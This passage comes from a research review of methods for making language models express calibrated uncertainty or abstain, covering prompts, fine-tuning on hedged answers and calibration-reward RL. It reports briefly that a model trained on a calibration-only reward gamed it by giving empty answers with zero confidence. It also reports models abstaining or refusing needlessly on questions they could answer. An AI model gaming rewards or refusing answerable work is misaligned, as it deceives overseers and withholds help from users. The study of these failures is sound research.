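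Removing the payoffs alone from GPT-5 mini's prompt raised coverage from 56% to 76% and selective risk from 36% to 43%. Removing the principles alone raised coverage to 68% and selective risk to 42%. Asking for a numerical confidence made this model answer more often. Without that request, coverage dropped to 25% and the model withheld many more right answers.

Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a simple cut-off that kept only the answers with the highest stated confidence. At the same coverage, the cut-off did slightly better on GPT-5 mini, with a selective risk of 32%. I-CALM did better on Llama, with a selective risk of 52% against 57% for the cut-off, and slightly better on Gemini. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the full prompt separated right from wrong answers better than a prompt with payoffs but no principles.

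### Why a large penalty has little effect

Zong and colleagues multiplied one payoff at a time by 100 and found that the size of the reward for abstaining mattered more than the size of the penalty for an error. The thresholds in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Payoffs (right, wrong, abstain) | Best threshold | Selective risk | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
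| +1, −1, +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% | 48% | 90% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 0.01 | 44.5% | 40% | 94% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 0.99 | 42.5% | 47% | 91% |
| +1, −1, +40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 78% | 68% |

A penalty of 100 makes abstaining the better choice on almost every question, yet GPT-5 mini behaved much as it did with a penalty of 1. A reward of 40 for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still gave 68% of its right answers, even though each earned 39 points less than abstaining would have. It seems to respond to the offer of a reward without working out which action scores highest. This test used one model on one dataset. Gemini and Llama responded weakly to payoffs, and the principles gave them their largest single improvement.

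Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also found that penalties had little effect, this time in more models. Their test, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for an abstention, and varies the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. Over that range, the confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining rises from 0.09 to 0.99. Yet the models barely changed how often they abstained on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

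The models' stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should have, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models failed to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to do so, and it made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then decided for each model when it should answer, by applying the best threshold to its stated confidence. This raised GPT-5 mini's average score on Humanity's Last Exam, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09 at penalties of 10 and above. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Even a perfect decision rule could not raise their scores to zero because their stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an average confidence of 0.89 and a calibration error of 0.50.

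An earlier experiment suggests why models ignore the penalty. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave graduate-level science questions to six models from 2024. A right answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When Wu and colleagues put the same payoffs into a gambling puzzle with no science question, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evaluate the bet on its own but didn't do so while also answering a question.

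Models scored better when separate prompts asked for an answer, a confidence, and the decision. On medical exam questions with a penalty of 8 for errors, this raised the average score from −0.57 to −0.16. A single prompt that listed the same three steps scored −0.60, so the separation mattered more than the instructions. But the separate prompts made models too cautious when the penalty for errors was small. With 4 points for a right answer and a penalty of 1, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

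The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' tests did respond to stated thresholds. Those prompts gave both the threshold and the penalty, so the models didn't have to calculate one from the other. That may explain part of the difference in results, but the models and questions also differed.

### When an extra option causes abstention

A prompt can also make models abstain more often without any instruction to be cautious. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4 nano abstained on 69% of the problems in one dataset, more than the 62% it had answered correctly without that option.

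Ling and colleagues found that replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate only slightly, by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described choosing "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The position of the option also made little difference.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model either works out the answer or guesses at random, the share it works out, a, satisfies a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.66, so a is about 0.32. In roughly a third of the abstentions, then, the model could have worked out the answer.

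Accuracy alone exaggerates this loss because it leaves out the drop in wrong answers. On average, right answers fell from 79% to 59% of the total, while wrong answers fell from 21% to 6%. Under the scoring rule with threshold t, that change raises the score when t is above about 0.58. The prompt didn't state a threshold, so it gave the models no basis for determining whether they were hedging too much.

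"Unknown" also may not have meant "I am unsure" here. In logic problems it can mean that the premises don't settle the question, and the models chose this explanation for at least 94.6% of their abstentions. On a separate set of problems where the premises did leave the answer open, they chose "Unknown" 85% of the time. Many of the unnecessary abstentions may therefore be reasoning errors, which an experimenter who counts only abstentions would mistake for humility.

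The effect nearly disappeared on questions with four possible answers, where adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Models also underuse such an option on medical questions. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. GPT-4o chose it most often, but in only 38% of cases. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that adding an abstention option to medical questions affected abstention more than altering the questions did. Abstention rates thus depend heavily on the format of the test, and a prompt that gives a sensible rate in one format may not in another.

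### The case for prompting

Despite these problems, prompting has practical advantages that no form of training shares. MetaFaith and I-CALM work on closed models and need no labelled training examples. An operator can try a prompt in an afternoon, use different payoffs for a medical service and a quiz app, and delete the text if it does harm. The improvements can also be large. On PopQA, I-CALM reduced GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from about 52 to 20 per 100 questions, though it also reduced right answers by about nine.

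Prompting saves less labeling than it first appears to. One line giving a model permission to abstain can leave it answering most questions or almost none, so an operator needs graded questions to find out how a prompt affects a particular model. Those questions should resemble the ones users will ask, because the answer format strongly affects abstention. Using separate prompts for answering, rating and deciding also adds model calls to every question.

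The evidence is mixed on whether newer and larger models respond better to these prompts. In the original MetaFaith tests, size helped only weakly within a model family. With the MetaFaith prompt and the corrected score, GPT-5 reached 0.61, below the 0.67 of the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better than both, at 0.70. These are final scores, so they don't measure how much the prompt improved each newer model. In the clinical test, GPT-5 had the highest hallucination rate of any model, at 81%.

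The best evidence that size helps comes from Ling and colleagues' tests of Google's open Gemma 4 models. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made the two smallest models abstain unnecessarily much more often. It made the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, more accurate with little increase in unnecessary abstention. Larger models may therefore be less easily misled by an extra option, which is different from being better at following an instruction to hedge.

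## Experiments that fine-tune models on hedged answers

Most people don't prompt a model to hedge, and its unprompted hedges are a poor guide to its errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers in its tests had no hedge, and that hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. SFT on suitably hedged answers can teach a model to hedge without being prompted.

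Some of this fine-tuning corrects problems caused by earlier training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were much worse calibrated than models that had only been pretrained.

### How developers build the dataset

Developers sample several answers to each question from the model they want to train and estimate how likely the model is to be right. They turn that estimate into a phrase, a number or "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the results. The estimate has to come from the same model, because a hedge that fits one model's knowledge may not fit another's.

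Suppose a model is asked where a little-known painter was born, and the right answer is Lyon. In ten samples, the model answers "Lyon" three times, "Paris" five times, and "Nice" and "Lille" once each. Developers can grade the samples, which gives an accuracy of 0.3. Or they can cluster the samples without knowing the right answer, by grouping answers with the same meaning and measuring the size of each group.

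The table shows what five recipes would teach the model. The 25% and 40% are made-up figures for illustration.

| Basis for the label | Calculation | Training response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with a cutoff of 0.5 | 3/10 is below 0.5 | "I don't know" |
| One graded sample | 30% chance that it is right | "Lyon. I am sure" if it is right, "Lyon. I am unsure" if not |
| Agreement with the other nine samples | Lyon 2/9, Paris 4/9, Nice and Lille 0/9 | Lyon is "unlikely", Paris "possible", Nice and Lille "impossible" |
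| Agreement, corrected for accuracy | 5/10 agree on Paris, and 25% of answers with that much agreement are right | "Paris", confidence 0.25 |
| Accuracy on similar questions | The model gets 40% of birthplaces right | "Paris", confidence 0.40 |

"I don't know" is a sensible label if users need to be 75% sure of an answer, but not if a 20% chance of being right is enough. Training with a cutoff therefore teaches the model a single confidence threshold, unless developers state the threshold in each training prompt and label the answers to match.

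Agreement labels assign higher confidence to Paris than to Lyon because they measure how consistent the model is, not whether it is right. Correcting for accuracy lowers the confidence attached to Paris, but it can't show that Lyon was the better answer.

The estimates are also noisy. If the model's true accuracy on a question is 30%, it will get at least five of ten samples right about 15% of the time, and a cutoff of 0.5 would then mark the question as known. With only one graded sample, that mistake would happen 30% of the time.

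### From arithmetic to "I am unsure"

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, reported what they believed was the first model to express calibrated confidence in its own answers in ordinary language. They fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3 on about 10,000 problems, mostly addition and subtraction. Each example paired GPT-3's answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. These labels are crude because, as Lin and colleagues point out, even 10 × 10 would get a low confidence if the model failed most two-digit multiplications.

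They then tested the model on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 in one comparison and 0.29 in the other. A constant confidence fitted to the training set scored 0.34. On multiplication and division, the model's scores in the same two comparisons were 0.16 and 0.13, and the constant's was 0.15.

Surface features could explain part of this. A simple formula based on the number of digits, the operation and the number format scored 0.30 on the questions with several answers, almost the same as the fine-tuned model's 0.29 in that comparison. On multiplication and division, the formula did worse than the model, scoring 0.18 against the model's 0.13.

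In the same experiment, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated with 50 labelled examples in its prompt, newly drawn for each question, as it was after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model already had internal features related to its uncertainty, so a few examples were enough to get the model to use them.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, applied the idea to factual questions. They graded one answer from the model to each training question, then trained it on the right answer followed by "I am sure" if its own answer had been correct and "I am unsure" if not. When the model did not know the answer, this taught it the right answer and also taught it to say it was unsure.

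Zhang and colleagues scored the results by average precision, which is high when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. On subjects absent from training, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six combinations of model and dataset. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, R-Tuning scored 77 on both datasets, compared with 64 and 67 for ordinary fine-tuning. With the 7-billion-parameter version, it scored 75 on the first dataset, compared with 78 for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues call the ability to refuse a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task, but that claim is stronger than these mixed results support.

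A variant of R-Tuning samples ten answers to each question and marks the half of the questions with the most disagreement as "unsure". It generally scored higher than the version that grades a single answer. The fixed proportion is a weakness, though, because a model that can answer almost every question in the dataset correctly would still be trained to express uncertainty about half of them.

R-Tuning became a standard method, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) chose it for its "broad adoption". Later methods replaced its two labels with a range of phrases or numbers. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) took each answer's P(True) from Google's Gemini 1.0 models, corrected it using one or two thousand graded answers, and converted the result into a phrase such as "highly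 unlikely". After training, the models' phrases were well calibrated on new questions from the same datasets.

The models' confidence on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was too unreliable to use for labelling, even after correction. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore left that dataset out of training.

More recent work has used similar labels in other ways. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's samples vary, calibrates that measure and uses it as a target for reinforcement learning. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that adds hedges to finished answers by rewriting them. Of the three confidence signals it tested, the one based on whether samples agree in meaning worked best.

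### A thousand graded answers against a prompt

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argue that prompting alone does not produce good confidence estimates. They used exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, but removed the answer choices so that models had to write their own answers. They used one prompt to ask for a percentage and another to measure P(True), and compared both with models they had trained on graded answers to predict whether an answer was right.

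The weakest fine-tuned model, LLaMA-2 7B, had a much higher AUROC than the best prompted model, even though the prompted models included the newer LLaMA-3. As models improved, their prompted confidence became slightly better at ranking answers but no better calibrated.

Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat the prompts and was almost as useful as training on 20,000. Adding more examples helped less after about 5,000. Training also needed a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. Averaged over six models, the penalty cut calibration error from 0.30 to 0.11 and raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.72.

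Results also depended on what was trained. In the version that took the least compute, Kapoor and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a small network, called a probe, to read its last layer. The probe beat the prompts on multiple-choice questions but did not do well when models wrote their own answers. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which changes the model's internal features, worked on both. Even when trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on written answers, LoRA with a suitable prompt outperformed a probe trained on written answers.

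In one test of what the models had learned, they kept the right-or-wrong labels but replaced the answers with incorrect ones, so that only the question could help predict the label. This model did about as well as a probe, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. Recognising difficult topics therefore explains part of the improvement, but the trained models also evaluate the answer.

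That evaluation doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. A developer could therefore train an open model to estimate how likely a closed model's answers are to be right, given a small set of that model's graded answers.

Kapoor and colleagues make a strong case against simple prompts, but they did not test confidence prompts with dozens of labelled examples, which had worked well for Lin and colleagues. Their method uses one set of weights to answer and another to estimate confidence, so the answer itself contains no hedge.

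### Putting the hedge in the answer

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge in the answer itself. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), uses agreement labels and doesn't require a set of correct answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA and gave each answer a phrase whose certainty matched how much the answer agreed with the other nine. Another language model worked the phrase into the sentence in one version, and a template added it at the end in the other.

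All ten answers, including the unusual ones, go into the training set, so the model should keep giving each answer about as often as before and change only the wording.

The table shows faithfulness on PopQA, scored as in MetaFaith.

| Method | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, phrase at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
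| FUT, phrase woven in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

A model that attached the same middling hedge to every answer would also score about 0.75, so the range of phrases is more convincing evidence than the scores. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo model called 34% of its answers "impossible", 7% "possible" and 2% "certain". If each phrase is counted as the midpoint of its range, the model's average confidence was about 29%, not far above its accuracy of 22%.

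However, these phrases can make answers sound strange. "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" sounds like a denial, even though Michell is the model's guess. More than half of this model's answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible", and "I don't know" would probably be clearer for most of them.

The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions, where the same model scored 0.76 and 0.77. The trained model was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the untrained model under an ordinary prompt. The gap widened to 3.0 to 6.6 points when the untrained model was prompted to hedge, because that prompt raised its accuracy. The test counted any response that contained the right answer as correct, which may have favoured longer responses.

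FUT worked better when the hedging phrase was part of the sentence, whereas Chaudhry and colleagues got the best calibration by putting it after the answer. Eikema and colleagues suggest that hedges within the sentence are more natural and so easier to learn. An advantage of putting the hedge at the end is that the model chooses it after writing the answer. The two groups measured different things on different models, so neither placement is clearly better.

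Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how well hedging tracked correctness before and after SFT. They sampled ten answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 200 SimpleQA questions and sorted the questions into five levels of uncertainty. For each level, larger models, including GPT-5, wrote sentences that gave the right answer with a suitable hedge or, at the least certain level, declined to answer. This produced 8,000 training examples. Tao and colleagues scored the results with a small model they had trained on human ratings to convert hedges into numbers.

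| Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | Calibration error, NQ-Open | AUROC, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Plain question, after SFT | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

SFT made the model's hedges useful on NQ-Open, a set of general factual questions, where they had been no better than chance. But the prompt did better than SFT on SimpleQA, the source of the training questions. The model remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA, partly because agreement between samples was a poor training signal there, with a calibration error of 0.49.

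AUROC here treats an abstention as zero confidence, so some of the gain may come from better-placed abstentions rather than better hedges. The prompt's effect also varied widely between models. On SimpleQA, it raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 for GPT-5.

### How far the training carries

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested whether the effects of fine-tuning transfer to new subjects and to a new kind of judgement. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on academic multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia. In one task, the model answered a question and gave a numerical confidence. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly.

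For the first task, they sampled each question several times and used the most common answer as the training response. They converted the level of agreement among the samples into the accuracy that usually went with it. On new questions from the training subjects, this correction lowered GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error from between 0.23 and 0.40 to between 0.04 and 0.08. AUROC hardly changed, so raw agreement was good at ranking answers but too high as a probability.

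On the subjects used for training, SFT reduced GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error by 0.57 on average and raised AUROC by 0.17, without changing accuracy. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The gains on new subjects were much smaller, averaging 0.03 for calibration error and 0.05 for AUROC. The table shows the model's results on the first task with three new datasets, after training on each task separately or on both.

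| Test set | Before training | Trained on single answers | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | | | | |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| **Calibration error** | | | | |
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
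| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Training on single answers improved the ranking of answers by confidence on all three datasets, but calibration got worse on the questions about misconceptions. A confidence scale fitted to one mix of questions can be wrong for another, even when the ranking improves.

Training on comparisons did not improve confidence in single answers, and training on single answers did not improve comparisons. If the model had learned to read one internal measure of uncertainty, each kind of training should have helped with the other task. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that it learned two separate routines.

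Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini the best AUROC on every new dataset. It also raised the model's comparison score, which is how often it chose the question on which its own samples agreed more, from 0.67 with comparison training alone to 0.73. For Llama, training on both tasks helped with single answers but lowered the comparison score from 0.69 to 0.66. Models trained on only one of the three subjects transferred less reliably, and some did worse than before training.

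Transfer can also fail when only the prompt changes. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out that instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had not learned to abstain by default, even though the other half of its training prompts also lacked the instruction.

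### Needless hedging

The main side effect of this training is that models express uncertainty on questions they could previously answer correctly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect of the simplest method, which replaces every wrong answer in the training data with "I don't know". Accuracy fell from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a loss of more than a third of the model's right answers in each case.

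Accuracy again leaves out the wrong answers the model withheld. On TriviaQA, abstaining at random on 37% of questions would lose the same number of right answers and also withhold about 20 wrong ones per 100 questions. The trained model distinguishes known from unknown questions only if it withholds more wrong answers than random abstention would.

Zhu and colleagues identify two causes. One is that very similar questions can get opposite labels. A model may correctly give one painter's birthplace but not another's, yet represent the two questions almost identically. Training then teaches it to answer one and say "I don't know" to the other, and it can end up abstaining on both. In their plot of Llama 3 8B's representations of MMLU questions, the questions it answered correctly overlapped heavily with those it didn't.

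The other cause is that fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues briefly trained the same model on questions it already answered well. Its accuracy then improved on 69% of the questions that it had previously got right less than half the time. The "I don't know" labels for those questions were based on the old model, so they were becoming less accurate as the model changed.

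Their remedy, CRaFT, uses this brief training as a rehearsal. It drops an "I don't know" example unless the model's accuracy on that question falls during the rehearsal. In the Lyon example, it would drop the question if the rehearsal raised the model's accuracy from three in ten to five in ten. From the remaining questions, it selects the known ones with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers. Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model.

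Zhu and colleagues report that CRaFT reduced needless refusals and improved overall performance. However, if the model always gets a question wrong in the same way, its answers are very consistent, so the question is unlikely to be selected as an "I don't know" example. The training therefore includes few examples that teach the model to express doubt where it is most confidently wrong.

Ordinary fine-tuning can instead inflate a model's confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that such fine-tuning raised the probabilities models gave to most of their outputs, whether or not the outputs improved. Developers who use token probabilities to decide when a model should hedge therefore need to measure them again after training.

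A model can also hedge too much because its training questions were harder than the ones it later answers. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 typically got 21% of the training problems right but 65% of the questions with several answers, and it carried its low confidence over to these easier questions. Chaudhry and colleagues limited the number of training examples at each confidence level, which prevents one phrase from dominating the data but doesn't guarantee the right balance for new questions.

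Needless hedging does less harm than needless abstention, because the user still sees the answer. FUT models also hedged needlessly. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model with woven-in phrases, 94 of 932 answers became less faithful after training. Faithfulness dropped most on questions where the model was very consistent but now worded its answers too cautiously.

Safety training can add to the problem. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used CRaFT to teach models to decline unknown questions and a separate method to teach them to decline harmful ones. Training on safety first substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers, but reversing the order avoided this.

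A model can also make its answer less specific instead of hedging it, for example by giving a decade when it is unsure of the year. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to do this. They gave vaguer answers when the original model was less confident, but they also answered questions that the original model had declined. A judge model preferred the original response in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of those the fine-tuned model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

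## Experiments that reward calibrated confidence and abstention

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model with a scoring rule instead of examples of hedging. Researchers have tried two kinds of rule. One scores the confidence that the model states with its answer, which users can compare with any threshold they choose. The other scores the model's choice to answer or abstain, which builds a single threshold into the model.

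### Scoring a stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy. The second subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, which is the Brier score for that answer.

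| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right answer | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Reward for a wrong answer | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Average if 90% of answers are right | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Average if 50% of answers are right | 0.09 | 0.25 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

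The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best to state its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. In theory, the model loses no accuracy by stating its confidence honestly.

The accuracy term is essential. Without it, an honest model would earn −p(1 − p), which is zero both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. Giving a bad answer with zero confidence is the easier way to earn zero. Damani and colleagues tried this calibration-only reward on a model that ordinary RL had already made accurate. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. When they applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy held at 62%, but the confidence ranked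 answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53).

The Brier score also matters because it is bounded. The logarithmic score, another standard measure of calibration, penalises confident errors without limit. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula above, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn less than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from five options and predicted the next one. The model stopped making valid predictions when trained with the logarithmic score, but got 34% right and was well calibrated when trained with the Brier score. The logarithmic score did not cause this failure on real questions, so the problem may arise only when the model is usually unsure.

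### RLCR against ordinary RL

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack information. In a second experiment, they trained it on 15,000 math problems. They mainly compared their method with ordinary RL, which rewards only right answers. They also trained a separate classifier to predict which of the ordinary RL model's answers were right.

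| Method | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on HotpotQA** | | | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
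| **Trained on mathematics** | | | | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary RL | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary RL and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR was about as accurate as ordinary RL and much better calibrated. The classifier is a tougher comparison, because the ordinary RL model was not trained to state its confidence. On mathematics, the classifier ranked answers better than RLCR did, but RLCR did better on new tasks in both experiments and needed only one model.

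Despite the improvement, calibration on new tasks can still be poor. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where only 12% of its answers were right. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Prompting the ordinary RL model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. On new tasks the prompt helped a little more, lowering the ordinary model's error from 0.46 to 0.39. RLCR without the analysis had an error of 0.26 on those tasks.

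In the mathematics experiment, a short round of SFT before RLCR improved calibration further, but accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the apparent loss of knowledge was a formatting habit.

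### A smoother target for confidence

A single right or wrong answer is a noisy guide to how confident a model should be. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, the Brier reward pulls its confidence towards 1 on some attempts and towards 0 on others, and only the average is correct. Jenane and colleagues instead give the model a fixed target for each question. They sample several answers, measure how much their meanings vary, and use graded answers to convert that variation into a probability of error. If the target is u* and the model states a probability of error u, its reward is

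1 − max(0.05, |u − u*|).

The model earns the full reward for being within five percentage points of the target. The answers stay fixed during this training, so the model cannot raise its reward by answering badly.

They trained Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Calibration error, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Calibration error, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
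|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Prompt with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Sampling-based target | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The two rewards ranked answers about equally well, so the advantage of the sampling-based target was in the scale of its confidence scores. The result on GSM8K is impressive, but it comes from one model and one new dataset, and calibration error on a single dataset can be low by luck. In the RLCR experiments, the ordinary RL model had a calibration error of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it was always highly confident and happened to get about 90% of the questions right. Like other measures based on agreement, the sampling-based target is also high when a model repeats the same mistake.

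An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, use the agreement among a model's answers to score each one. The model answers a question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". An answer marked "sure" earns a point if at least half of the ten share its meaning, and one marked "unsure" earns a point if fewer do. A separate reward for accuracy discourages the model from repeating the same wrong answer. They count "unsure" as an abstention.

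One experiment used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Llama 3 8B on one set of factual questions and compared it with R-Tuning, the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) method that teaches a model to say "I am sure" or "I am unsure". On questions like those in training, R-Tuning scored higher overall, with 79 to the RL model's 74. On TriviaQA, which neither had trained on, the RL model answered 62% of questions correctly without marking them "unsure", close to the original model's 68%, compared with 26% for R-Tuning. The RL model also had a better balance of caught errors and needless abstentions, so it was not simply answering more often.

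### A final score or a warning along the way

A confidence score stated after the reasoning can't influence that reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares such a score with a marker that the model writes during its reasoning whenever it is unsure of a fact. The reward for the final score is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's formula multiplied out.

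The model answers whether or not it uses the marker, but the marker changes the score. A right answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scores −2 without it and 0 with it. At probability p of being right, the average score is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker gives a higher average score when p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

On five sets of factual questions, RL training with the final score lowered calibration error from 0.36 to 0.04 and made the model slightly more accurate. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Two SFT methods cut that share to between 7% and 9%, but they left calibration error above 0.20 and made the model less accurate.

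Better formatting could explain the marker's entire accuracy gain. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29% on average across six datasets, but the share of responses with a properly formatted final answer also rose, from 59% to almost 100%. Among properly formatted responses, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

Training made the marker catch more errors, but it also produced more false warnings. Guo and colleagues prompted an untrained model to use the marker, and it flagged 44% of its wrong answers and about 5% of its right ones. The trained system flagged 88% and about 25%.

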